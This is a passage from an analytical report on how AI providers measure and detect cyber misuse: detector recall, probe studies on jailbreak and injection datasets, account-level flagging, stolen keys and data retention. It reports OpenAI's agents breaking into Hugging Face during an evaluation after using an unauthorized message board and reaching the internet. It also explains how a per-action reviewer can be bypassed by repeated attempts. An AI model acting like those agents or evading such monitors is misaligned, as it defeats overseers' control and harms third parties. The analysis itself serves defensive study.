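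Criminals can also acquire signs of legitimacy. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker who broke into and extorted two companies, and who claimed to have also collected bug bounties (payments for reporting security flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from them. A reviewer who saw only the bounties might have taken the attacker for a security researcher.

Corroboration helps most with cases a provider has already found. Anthropic links one set of attacks to Russian espionage. These attacks reached victims through hotel Wi-Fi, a method Microsoft had described in a July report. Martin (2026) notes in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that Anthropic also released indicators of compromise, technical traces that other security teams can look for in their own systems. This evidence makes it more likely that the reported cases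 were real attacks, but it does not show how many others Anthropic missed.

### Reviewing only what the detector flagged

In the earlier example, a detector raised about 1,090 flags in a million conversations, and 90 of them were correct. Reviewers who read every flag could calculate the detector's precision but not its recall, because any attacks it missed are among the 998,910 conversations they did not read. This problem is called verification bias. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) explains that a random sample of flagged items is enough to estimate precision, but estimating recall requires searching the items the system did not flag.

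The same mistake occurs outside security. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examines a language model that labelled job postings as remote or not. A researcher who checked only a sample of the postings labelled "remote" would have found the label almost always right and missed the remote jobs that the model had failed to label.

Tips from partners can make the bias harder to spot. If outsiders report ten attacks that the detector missed, and reviewers confirm them, it is tempting to calculate recall as 90 out of 100. But those ten are only the misses that somebody noticed. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) shows that such reports give a ceiling on recall. If T is the number of violations the provider caught and C is the number of confirmed reports of violations it missed, then

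**recall ≤ T / (T + C)**

The ceiling here is 90%, but only if T includes everything the provider caught. If a separate team had found 30 more attacks through account reviews, the true ceiling for the provider's whole system would be 120 out of 130, or about 92%.

To put a lower bound on recall, reviewers have to read a random sample of unflagged conversations. If a share p of unflagged conversations were attacks, the chance of finding none in a sample of n would be (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so when a sample contains no attacks, analysts commonly treat 3/n as the highest plausible rate. For a sample of 10,000, that rate is 0.03%, or about 300 missed attacks per million unflagged conversations. If the classifier caught 90 attacks, its recall could be as low as 90 out of 390, or 23%.

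| Unflagged conversations reviewed, none harmful | Misses still plausible per million | Lowest plausible recall |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 300 | 23% |
| 30,000 | 100 | 47% |
| 100,000 | 30 | 75% |
| 300,000 | 10 | 90% |

At five minutes each, 300,000 reviews would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one person. If the reviewers found one attack, the plausible number of misses would rise from 10 to about 16 per million, and recall could be as low as 85%. The calculation assumes reviewers recognise every attack they read.

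A language model could do the reading, but its false positives would far outnumber the real attacks it found. If 10 in a million unflagged conversations are attacks, a model with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate labels about 1,009 per million as attacks, and only 9 of those are real. Analysts can rearrange the earlier flag-rate identity to recover the true share of attacks, a step called the Rogan–Gladen correction, but they need to know the model's false-positive rate very precisely. If the true rate were 0.11% instead of 0.1%, the corrected estimate would be too high by about 111 attacks per million, which is more than the detector caught. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) also finds that the labeller's false-positive rate dominates the error when violations are rare. It adds that analysts should estimate the labeller's error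 rates on a sample drawn the same way as the main sample, because the model may make more mistakes on some kinds of content than on others.

People could instead read every conversation the model labelled harmful, only about 300 of the 300,000. This would remove the false positives, but the result would depend on the model's recall, which nobody has measured on attacks the first detector missed.

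### Substitutes for reading everything

Reviewers can save effort by concentrating on conversations that scored just below the detector's threshold. Suppose they read the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged conversations and find eight attacks, then read a random 10,000 of the remaining 989,000 or so and find none. The estimate is eight missed attacks and a recall of 92%. But each conversation in the random sample represents about 99, so finding one attack there would add about 99 to the estimated misses and cut recall to 46%. Sampling by score works well for attacks that scored just below the threshold. But an attack that the detector fails to recognise at all may get a very low score and fall in the group where reviewers read only about one conversation in 99.

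Another method, which ecologists use to count animals, compares two detectors. If detector A catches 90 attacks, detector B catches 60 and they share 45, then A caught 45 of B's 60, or 75%. If the detectors are independent, 75% is also an estimate of A's recall overall, and the total number of attacks is

**N = (90 × 60) / 45 = 120**

However, two classifiers trained on the same examples tend to miss the same attacks. If another 120 attacks used a method that neither classifier detects, the overlap would be unchanged and the estimate would still be 75%, but A's true recall would be 90 out of 240, or 37.5%. Comparing a classifier with victims' reports should be safer, because victims notice attacks in a different way, although careful attackers may still escape both.

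Tips from partners report real attacks and often come with strong labels, but they over-represent attacks that a victim noticed and somebody could trace to the provider. They may also arrive months after the attack, when the provider has already deleted the unflagged sessions that would show what the detector missed.

Providers can instead create attacks to test the classifier, either through red-team exercises, in which testers play the attacker, or by having a language model write synthetic attacks in any quantity. If the classifier catches 270 of 300, its recall on attacks like these is 90%, plus or minus about three percentage points. But real attackers may use a different mix of methods. If the classifier catches 95% of familiar attacks and 20% of unfamiliar ones, and 40% of real attacks are unfamiliar, its recall on real attacks is 65%.

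OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence that refusals have improved on the jailbreaks in that set, but not that Astra would refuse 91.5% of requests from real attackers. OpenAI also retests jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that its safeguards still cover them, but a perfect score would show only that known weaknesses remain fixed.

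### Detectors on unseen datasets

Several studies have measured how far performance falls when malicious prompts come from an unfamiliar source. Fomin trained linear probes on 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts included jailbreaks, harmful requests and hidden instructions. When training and test prompts came from the same datasets, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn for testing and trained the probe on the rest, the AUROC was 0.912. Across four models, the gap between the two AUROCs ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

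The average combines very different results. At one fixed threshold, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of attacks in the unseen InjecAgent dataset but only 42.8% of harmful requests in HarmBench. On a smaller Qwen model, the same method caught none of the InjecAgent attacks. The false positive rate ranged from 0.4% on ordinary instructions to 17.4% on emails from the energy company Enron. A provider could not have predicted the rate of missed attacks or false positives from the standard test.

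The gap may arise because the probes learn to recognise where a prompt came from. Many of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe that recognises the source can label the prompt correctly, and a separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. But removing 14 features that seemed to act as such shortcuts barely changed the AUROC, so Fomin does not claim that they cause the gap. Seven standard remedies also failed to close it.

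*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) offers more direct evidence that probes learn superficial patterns. The researchers replaced the harmful part of each malicious prompt and kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Their probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts. When the researchers paraphrased these prompts, the probes correctly classified at least 83% of them as harmless.

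Wang and colleagues' probes also did much worse than Fomin's on unseen attacks. On the same Llama model, they caught 7.5% or 29% of HarmBench, depending on the training data. Fomin's better result may be due to more varied training, since each of Wang's probes was trained on only one malicious dataset. However, the two studies also used different classifiers.

AUROC can be high even when a detector catches few attacks at a usable threshold. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) measured recall on unseen datasets with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They also tried following the user's message with a short instruction to classify the input as malicious or benign, and reading the model's activations at that instruction. The table shows four of their nine results for Llama-3.1-8B.

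| Unseen dataset | AUROC | Recall | Recall with added instruction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 0.828 | 4.9% | 31.6% |
| Deepset (prompt injection) | 0.800 | 5.9% | 30.5% |
| WildJailbreak (jailbreaks) | 0.917 | 18.0% | 42.7% |
| AdvBench (harmful instructions) | 0.983 | 77.7% | 94.4% |

Averaged over all nine datasets, recall rose from 31% to 51%. The gain was similar on a Gemma model but under five points on a Qwen model, where recall on Mosscap fell from 14.9% to 0.5%. These figures are for a 1% false-positive rate, which is ten times the rate in the running example, so recall would probably be lower at that example's stricter threshold.

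None of these studies tested a commercial cyber classifier. David and Fomin used chat-style benchmarks and did not test multi-turn conversations or tool-call records, which make up much of an agent's session. A provider can train on its own traffic, which should reduce the gap. Specialised training does not remove the problem, though, because Kramár and colleagues' Gemini probe was built specifically to detect cyber misuse and still missed many rewritten attacks.

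### OpenAI's claim about the Hugging Face incident

Replaying a known incident avoids doubt about whether test attacks are realistic, but one incident is a very small sample. A detector with a recall of 5% would still have one chance in 20 of catching it. By the same standard as before, a detector would have to catch 29 out of 29 independent incidents to show that its recall is at least 90%, and its developers would have to avoid tuning it on those incidents first.

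In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation that ran without the company's usual safeguards. OpenAI said in September that it believed "our production safeguards at the time would have prevented" the incident, citing retrospective tests.

The best evidence for this comes from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. According to the report, the classifiers that screen customers' requests would have flagged high-risk answers in ExploitGym, the evaluation the agents were working on. This is plausible because ExploitGym requires working exploits, which the classifiers are supposed to block. But they would then have prevented the incident by stopping the evaluation itself, so the result does not show whether they would catch an agent that starts with permitted work and then attacks somebody else's server.

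OpenAI also tested auto-review, in which a second model checks tool calls that need elevated permissions. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. That could be enough if the first flag ends the run, but if a flag blocks only the one action, the agent can try again. If the reviewer independently has a 5% chance of missing each attempt, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 50 attempts gets through. OpenAI also found that the standard instructions and tools of Codex, its coding agent, could cut the tendency to compromise outside infrastructure to less than 1% of the baseline. If 500 agents would otherwise have tried, a few could still do so.

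In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says that a replay of the incident shows its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. These monitors were not running on the evaluations at the time. For its investigation, however, OpenAI had used hindsight to improve its monitors' recall on these behaviours. If the current system includes those improvements, the replay tested it on an incident that had been used to improve it. OpenAI also gives no false-positive rate for the replay, and a monitor that raised an alert about every evaluation would have given the same warning.

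An alert prevents an attack only if somebody acts on it in time. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an OpenAI team had noticed agents using an unauthorized message board and reaching the internet in late May, and that a June alert did not stop the evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on six days of work at OpenAI intended to understand how the agents behaved, so it does not settle whether acting on those signals would have prevented the breach.

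OpenAI's tests therefore indicate that the default safeguards would probably have interrupted this evaluation. Because recall has not been measured on other incidents, the tests are only weak evidence that the safeguards would stop the next one, particularly if it begins with a task that the classifiers allow.

### Anthropic's claim about Fable and Mythos

Anthropic's September report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cyber cases involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic states that "no malicious activity was found on Claude Fable or Mythos". It did find one case of another kind involving Fable or Mythos, an illicit attempt at distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers.

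The absence of cyber cases is stronger evidence that few or no operations took place if Anthropic's investigators were likely to find each one. The table shows the largest number of operations that could have taken place with at least a 5% chance that investigators would find none of them.

| Chance of finding each operation | Operations that could have gone unnoticed |
|---:|---:|
| 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
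| 23% | 11 |
| 5% | 58 |

Anthropic has not said which row applies. Martin notes that Anthropic's report gives no broader figures on the scale of the misuse it detects, and Anthropic describes the published cases as the most notable and novel, not as typical. The claim presumably also leaves out attempts that the classifiers blocked.

Attackers also had less time to use Fable 5 than the older models, because it came out only in June. Suppose investigators found 20 operations on the other models, and Fable and Mythos had 5% as much exposure to attackers. If misuse and detection were equally likely on both groups of models, investigators would expect to find one operation on Fable and Mythos, and would have about a 37% chance of finding none.

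Fallback could also hide attempts to misuse Fable 5, because investigators who sort cases by the model that replied would count an attack under Opus even if the attacker had chosen Fable. Anthropic would then find no malicious activity on Fable partly because its safeguards had moved that activity to another model. The safeguards would have worked, but Anthropic could not conclude that attackers had avoided Fable.

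Because the same team found serious operations on Anthropic's other models, the claim is evidence against large-scale misuse of Fable and Mythos that resembles those cases. It is much weaker evidence against misuse by a few careful intruders, whose sessions the investigators may never have had a reason to open. Anthropic could strengthen the claim by publishing how many unflagged Fable and Mythos sessions its reviewers had read, or by planting mock operations in the traffic without warning the investigators and reporting how many they found.

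## Judging accounts instead of single requests

An intruder can divide an operation into requests that each look harmless. They might ask which of a company's servers are visible from the internet and, two days later, ask for a script that copies a large database quickly. System administrators ask for both. The requests become suspicious only when analysed together. An account-level detector can do this and find that they concern the same company, and that the user doesn't seem to work there.

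### Counting flags across an account

Even a weak classifier can be useful if a provider counts its flags over time. Suppose a classifier flags 1% of an ordinary user's requests and 30% of an attacker's, and every account sends 50 requests. If the provider investigated every account with at least one flag, it would investigate 39% of ordinary users. If it waited for five flags, it would investigate only 0.015% of them, or about one in 7,000, and would still catch nearly every attacker. When the classifier flags each request independently with probability p, the chance of reaching five flags is

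**P(at least 5) = 1 − Σⱼ C(50, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)⁵⁰⁻ʲ, for j = 0 to 4**

where C(50, j) is the number of ways to choose j requests out of 50.

| Share of the account's requests flagged | At least one flag | At least five flags |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 39% | 0.015% |
| 5% | 92% | 10% |
| 10% | 99.5% | 57% |
| 30% | Nearly 100% | 99.98% |

The rule needs a fixed window because an ordinary user who sends 5,000 requests in a year will get about 50 flags. Even with a window of 50 requests, that user has about a 1.4% chance of reaching five flags in at least one of the year's 100 windows.

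The rule fails for a professional penetration tester, because her flags all result from her job and so are not independent accidents. If the classifier flags 30% of her requests, the rule catches her as reliably as it catches an attacker flagged at the same rate. Collecting more data does not help, because after 500 requests each has about 150 flags, which show that both do work resembling hacking but not whether anyone authorized it.

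False flags fall mostly on security work, as described earlier, and the five-flag rule makes the imbalance worse. Suppose 3% of harmless accounts belong to security professionals, and the classifier flags 30% of their requests but only 0.1% of everyone else's. The average false-flag rate across harmless accounts is still about 1%, but the rule now catches about 3% of those accounts. Among 100,000 accounts, including ten attackers, the provider would have to investigate about 3,000 harmless accounts, compared with 15 if every harmless account had the same 1% rate.

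Ordinary developers can have runs of flags too. A coding agent may send the same file back to the model at every step, so one misleading line could produce five flags in a few minutes. Counting flagged sessions instead of individual flags would reduce this error, but it would not help the tester, who does similar work every day.

OpenAI used account-level restrictions when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* that repeated flags could send all of an account's requests to a weaker model until the user qualified for trusted access or the restriction expired. Users documented dozens of false positives on the product's GitHub page. OpenAI acknowledged that its systems could mistake legitimate work for misuse, and said it planned to move to request-level checks in most cases. A mistaken account-level restriction is more disruptive than a mistaken check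 on one request because it affects everything the user does, including work unrelated to security.

### From signal to ban

Because flags cannot separate testers from attackers, investigators also look for evidence outside the conversation. An account's history shows whether the user's security work developed over months or began on the day the account opened. Payment details and network infrastructure can connect the account to others the provider has already banned. Security companies, governments and journalists can supply information that the provider does not have in its own records.

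In one case unrelated to hacking, Anthropic found an account that someone had opened with a randomly generated email address shortly before using it. Its operator logged in through proxies (intermediary servers) that a banned group of accounts also used. Each of these facts could be innocent, since privacy-conscious people also use proxies and new customers have no history. Together they are stronger evidence, unless they all have the same innocent cause.

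Linking accounts can reveal an operation that no single account would. If an attacker spreads 50 requests across ten accounts, each account averages 1.5 flags and probably attracts no attention, while the group has about 15. But linking also adds up false positives. If a provider wrongly linked ten ordinary users who share an office network, their 500 requests would produce five flags on average. The group would then have about a 56% chance of reaching the five-flag threshold, unless the provider raised the threshold to match the larger number of requests.

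Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organization behind them before acting, because banning accounts one at a time may achieve little. According to Anthropic, operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba ran a large campaign to train a rival model on Claude's answers. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 of the campaign's accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Some of those accounts also carried requests from two other Chinese companies, so accounts that share infrastructure do not always share an owner.

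A provider can also ask for more evidence before it bans an account. If Anthropic's systems detect signs of unauthorized resale or use from an unsupported country, Anthropic can require the user to verify their identity, and it bans those who fail. This gives some innocent users a chance to clear themselves, although those without acceptable documents could still fail.

Wrongly restricted users also need a way to appeal. OpenAI lets users report mistaken rerouting and may let them retry a failed verification for trusted access. However, it says its support staff cannot override a verification decision or give details of the checks behind it. Keeping the checks secret makes them harder to evade but leaves innocent users less able to correct a mistake. Successful appeals could help a provider estimate its false-positive rate, but the estimate would leave out users who gave up or switched providers.

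### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

The most detailed public evidence about malicious cyber accounts comes from Anthropic's June 2026 study. Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after its automated safeguards and investigators identified them. These were only some of the accounts banned in that period, chosen because Anthropic had enough detail about what they did.

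The researchers summarised each account's activity and matched the behaviour in the summary to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' techniques under 14 tactics, which are goals such as gaining access or stealing data. They recorded 13,873 observations covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques. The average of 16.7 observations per account is close to the median of 16 different techniques, so each technique was probably counted once per account, however often the account used it. The total is therefore a poor measure of how many attacks took place.

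| Activity for which the account used AI | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---:|
| Any tactic for evading defences | 84.4% |
| Developing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or information | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a local system | 55.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Only 54 accounts used AI for lateral movement, which means going from one compromised machine to others in the same network. Most accounts used AI to prepare for attacks, and far fewer used it to make decisions inside a victim's network. But these figures cover only what Anthropic could observe. An attacker could get a program from Claude and then move through the network without using Claude again.

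Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, called the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES). It adds together three components:

**risk score = threat profile of the user + model's contribution to the harm + observed or potential impact**

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply their components, because an attack fails if an essential component is missing. Guru and colleagues wanted a score that would still flag an account when one component was absent or unknown. For example, someone might use Claude to write working malware without leaving any evidence of a victim, or an inexperienced user might produce a self-spreading exploit by accident, with no malicious intent. Multiplication could reduce the score to zero in both cases.

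Adding component scores can give very different accounts the same total. Suppose three components have equal weight. An account that scores 90% on threat profile, 90% on the model's contribution and zero on impact gets 60 out of 100, as does an account that scores 60% on all three. Investigators might respond to these two accounts very differently. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

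Technical skill was only weakly related to risk. The researchers removed skill from the risk score, to avoid comparing it with itself, and found a correlation of r = 0.28 with the remaining components. Skill therefore accounts for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. The number of techniques was also weakly related to risk, with a correlation of 0.27. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The state-sponsored operation GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100 with 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts used.

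These results support Anthropic's view that AI lets less skilled people do work that used to require experts. But the correlation between skill and risk could also be weaker because of which accounts Anthropic catches. If it mostly notices unskilled users when they do something very harmful, and skilled users escape unless they make a mistake, skill and risk would be less correlated among banned accounts than among attackers in general.

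Lateral movement was the strongest marker of a high score. The 54 accounts that used AI for it averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Part of this relationship may be built into the score, since Guru and colleagues give lateral movement one of the highest risk weights. The finding is useful for deciding which accounts to investigate first, but it is weak evidence that lateral movement independently predicts harm.

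### Whether attackers became more dangerous

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher, mentioned earlier, rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. If the sample was split evenly between the two halves, the sampling error of the difference would be about three percentage points, so chance could not plausibly explain the rise.

Selection is a much more plausible explanation. Even if the population of attackers stayed the same, with 33.5% posing a medium or higher risk, the whole increase could appear if these riskier attackers became about 2.5 times as likely as the others to enter the sample in the second half. Better detectors could have this effect, as Guru and colleagues partly acknowledge, and so could better records. The sample includes only accounts with enough detail to map, and a coding agent's commands and results reveal much more about an intrusion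 than a short chat does. About 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, so a move from chat to agents during the year could have made later operations easier to document.

Instrument drift could also have raised the scores, because they draw partly on Anthropic's safety classifiers, which may have changed during the year.

Guru and colleagues' best evidence for a real increase is that the techniques changed too. Account discovery, which means identifying the user accounts on a compromised system, rose by 8.9%, and automated theft of data rose by 6.2%. The development of malware and other tools fell by 12%, and phishing fell by 8.6%. We would expect these changes if attackers were using AI more often after breaking in, and they do not depend on how the score weights each technique. But the evidence comes from the same selected accounts, the researchers call the shift subtle, and the median number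 of techniques stayed at 16.

The average attacker probably did become somewhat more dangerous, but the 1.7-fold rise is not a reliable estimate of how much. A share can rise while the total falls, so the rise also cannot support the study's claim that there were more attackers. Anthropic could test the increase by running the detectors from the first half on stored traffic from both halves and scoring the accounts they find with one fixed version of ARiES. It could also compare only accounts it learned of through outside tips, provided the sources of those tips had not changed.

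Comparisons with later years will be harder because Anthropic has expanded its classifiers and probes to look for techniques associated with high scores. If the expansion works, the next sample of banned accounts will contain more high-risk users even if attackers behave as before.

### Stolen keys and resold access

The study also treats each account as one "actor", which is often wrong. If one group ran ten of the accounts that used lateral movement, the 54 accounts in that category would represent at most 45 actors. When credentials are stolen, the person using the account is not the customer the provider knows.

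A program identifies itself to a provider with an API key, a secret string linked to a customer's account. Anyone who steals the key can send requests that appear to come from that customer. Anthropic's September report describes GTG-50014, its label for a cluster of suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters. They stole AI keys during their intrusions and used one, which belonged to an Anthropic customer, for about three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain that they compromised. The customer's good history and payment record helped hide the attackers.

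A large customer's normal traffic can also hide an attacker's flags. Suppose a company sends 10,000 requests a day and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of them, producing about 100 flags a day with a standard deviation of about ten. An intruder who adds 50 requests, 30% of them flagged, raises the count to about 115. Those 15 extra flags would stand out on a new account with only 50 requests, but on this account they are only about one and a half standard deviations above normal.

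The provider can judge each key or end user in an account separately, comparing its current activity with its own past activity. A customer-service program that suddenly starts scanning networks is suspicious even if the company's total flag count looks normal. When investigators conclude that a key is stolen, they should cancel it without banning the customer, who is a victim.

Other thieves were harder to follow from one account to the next. GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacktivist who targeted European political parties, ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist rotated among them and blended in with the owners' traffic, so one operation spanned several accounts that also contained legitimate work. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, stole keys from an AI vendor and switched to them from their own. An analyst who watched only the original account might have concluded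 that the attacker had stopped.

Resold access causes the opposite problem, because one account can serve many people. Anthropic found a single account that relayed requests for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. The customer who drew Anthropic's attention was drafting a grant application for virus research, not hacking. If one customer had been hacking, the others' harmless requests would have made the evidence harder to spot, and banning the account would have cut off every customer.

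Some of the people behind these requests may not know that they are using Claude. Anthropic says the Chinese company Moonshot AI forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and presented the answers as its own model's. Conversely, GTG-50021 sold what it claimed was cheap access to Claude but sent customers' requests to a different model, and stole their Anthropic credentials for other resellers to use. Those customers' requests would have been missing from Anthropic's telemetry, and other people's requests could have appeared under the customers' accounts.

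### Verified access as evidence

Providers can make an account more informative by checking who controls it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) launched the company's program for verified defenders in February, and the program is now part of Daybreak, its suite of security products. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individuals must pass several identity checks, including one of their government ID. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) dates the current tiers, Blue and Red, to August.

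The Blue tier is for work such as analysing malware and responding to incidents, while the Red tier is for authorized security assessments and controlled vulnerability research. Individuals can apply only for Blue. Blue users get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but on Astra OpenAI generally keeps the standard safeguards unless the user's organization has approval for Red. Even then, users must turn Daybreak on before a request gets the looser treatment. An analyst comparing refusals between verified and ordinary accounts therefore needs to know the tier, model and Daybreak setting for each request.

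Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program asks for more evidence at higher levels.

| Tier | Work it allows | Evidence, besides identity checks |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, validating vulnerabilities | Description of the security work |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development | For a testing firm, a professional accreditation or recent credit for finding a catalogued flaw, for example |
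| Specialized Access | Authorized testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Authority to test such systems, and details of work the tier below does not allow |

Verification is stronger evidence than a claim of authorization typed into a prompt. In the earlier example, one in 50 senders of a request is an attacker. If 80% of defenders but only 4% of attackers could pass verification, about one in 980 verified senders would be an attacker. A provider could then answer many requests from verified users that it would block from an unknown user.

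Verification confirms a customer's identity, but not their permission to attack a particular target. Anthropic requires in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. OpenAI limits Daybreak users to systems they own or have explicit permission to test. Customers make these commitments before doing the work, and a genuine testing firm could still break them or exceed the scope of a contract.

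Both companies also restrict who may benefit from a verified account. OpenAI bans members from reselling or passing on their access, although a separate partner program lets approved companies build its cyber models into security products. Anthropic requires separate approval for client work. In its managed-service arrangement, clients receive only the finished work. The verified firm's staff must operate the model and review the results, which keeps the people Anthropic has checked in control of the account.

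A verified account is especially valuable to a thief because its requests face fewer blocks, and Anthropic reports that some groups have tried to reach restricted models through trusted access programs. OpenAI therefore gave individual members until October 1 to add a physical security key to their accounts. Anthropic requires members who use API keys for Defense Access to replace them at least every seven days, and will stop allowing API keys on that tier from December 15. GTG-50014 used its stolen key for three weeks. A seven-day limit could have cut that to one week, unless the attackers could also have stolen the replacement keys.

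Lack of verification is weak evidence of bad intent. Anthropic may refuse an organization because of the legal environment in its country or because it mainly serves military or police customers. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. It also removed access from some individual Blue members after correcting a technical problem in its verification process, which changed their risk status although their behaviour was the same.

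Verification is most useful when the provider can check what the customer does afterwards. Anthropic normally requires members of its program to accept data retention so that it can monitor for misuse. However, organizations with a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos can use the program with zero data retention. They get wider access to cyber capabilities, but investigators have nothing to review later.

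## Traffic that providers serve but cannot read

Some customers other than verified security firms also have sessions that leave investigators little to review. Coverage is the share of use that an analysis can examine, and it can differ between analyses. Suppose a provider stores 70% of its conversations in a form it can read and discards the other 30% after replying. A classifier that runs while the model answers covers every conversation, but a search through last month's conversations covers only the stored 70%, and any misuse rate calculated from that search applies only to the stored conversations.

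Coverage also depends on whether the analyst counts conversations, accounts or work by coding agents. The unreadable 30% of conversations might come from only 2% of accounts, if those accounts belong to large companies, and might include half of all work by coding agents.

### Four kinds of unreadable content

Zero data retention normally leaves providers no stored content to analyse. At OpenAI, it keeps prompts and replies out of the abuse monitoring logs, which otherwise hold them for up to 30 days along with classifier outputs. OpenAI and Anthropic each offer it only to customers they have approved, and some features still store data because they can't work without it. For example, Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists batch jobs, which the company keeps for 29 days.

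A provider can also store content but bar its staff from reading it. Under an arrangement called Private Retention, OpenAI keeps a customer's content in encrypted logs that staff cannot read unless the law requires it. Software can still analyse these logs, so automated detection could cover all of the content, but staff cannot open a flagged session to check whether the flag was correct.

A cloud company that resells a model may hold the content instead of the model's developer. Microsoft says prompts and replies on its Azure cloud are not available to OpenAI. An attacker who used OpenAI's models through both Azure and OpenAI's own API would therefore leave part of the evidence with each company. Who can read the traffic can also differ between products on the same cloud. Anthropic handles the data for Claude in Microsoft Foundry and for one of the two versions of Claude on Google Cloud,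 while Google handles it for the other.

Finally, a provider may store content that is too sensitive to analyse freely. A coding agent that repairs a login page may read passwords, API keys and unreleased source code. Google's CodeMender, an agent that finds and fixes software flaws, stores snippets of customers' code so that long scans can resume. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, CodeMender clears the code within seconds of a scan ending and deletes the rest of the session record after seven days. After that, an investigator probably could not find out which flaws the scan had found.

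A provider could replace secrets with placeholders before analysis, but this may remove the evidence of whether a password in a session belongs to the user or to a victim. If the software always gave the same password the same placeholder, analysts could at least notice when one password appeared in the sessions of two unrelated customers.

### What the contracts allow

The table summarises current terms, which are often stricter for the models most capable of hacking.

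| Service | Usual terms | Terms for the most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Logs last up to 30 days, and approved customers can exclude content | OpenAI can withdraw the exemption for a particular customer and model |
| Anthropic API | Approved customers get zero data retention | Fable and Mythos require 30 days of storage, with some exceptions |
| Microsoft Azure, OpenAI models | Microsoft may store a sample of suspicious content for human review, which approved customers can turn off | Turning it off may be harder on some advanced models |
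| Amazon Bedrock | Depends on the model: AWS stores nothing for Claude Opus 4.8, and flagged traffic for up to 30 days for most OpenAI models | AWS stores all Fable traffic for up to 30 days, with some exceptions |
| Google Cloud | Google may store flagged prompts for up to 90 days | Google stores all Fable, Mythos and flagship OpenAI traffic for up to 30 days, with some exceptions |

Exemptions often go to the largest customers. Microsoft considers applications only from customers that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible program. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement from the 90-day logging by default. For the Cyber Permissive version of Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest frontier model, the same customers are exempt only from human review, and Google may still log their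 prompts and replies for 30 days.

The biggest change in 2026 came with Fable 5. On June 9, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for its most capable models on every platform, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Data from earlier models on Bedrock had stayed with AWS, but Fable 5 customers initially had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). AWS has since dropped that requirement, and its *Data retention* now says that AWS does not share content with model providers and that AWS staff carry out the human review Anthropic requires.

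Anthropic said in September that it had found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. If AWS alone could read the Bedrock sessions for part of the period this claim covers, the claim depends partly on what AWS detected and passed on.

It is less clear who can read Fable 5 sessions on Google Cloud. Google's terms require customers to enable sharing with Anthropic, but under Anthropic's terms the stored data stays in the cloud provider's environment. Both could be true if Anthropic's tools run inside that environment. Google does say model providers also deploy automated tools to analyse these logs.

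In September, Anthropic began offering zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 to eligible customers while it builds a new monitoring system. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* gives December 31, 2026 as the end of this exception on Bedrock. The share of Fable traffic that investigators can read has therefore probably fallen since September, which can look like a fall in misuse. If investigators found 20 operations a month when they could read all the traffic, and 30% of it then became unreadable, they would find about 14, assuming that operations were spread evenly across the traffic and that finding them required stored content.

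### Detection without storage

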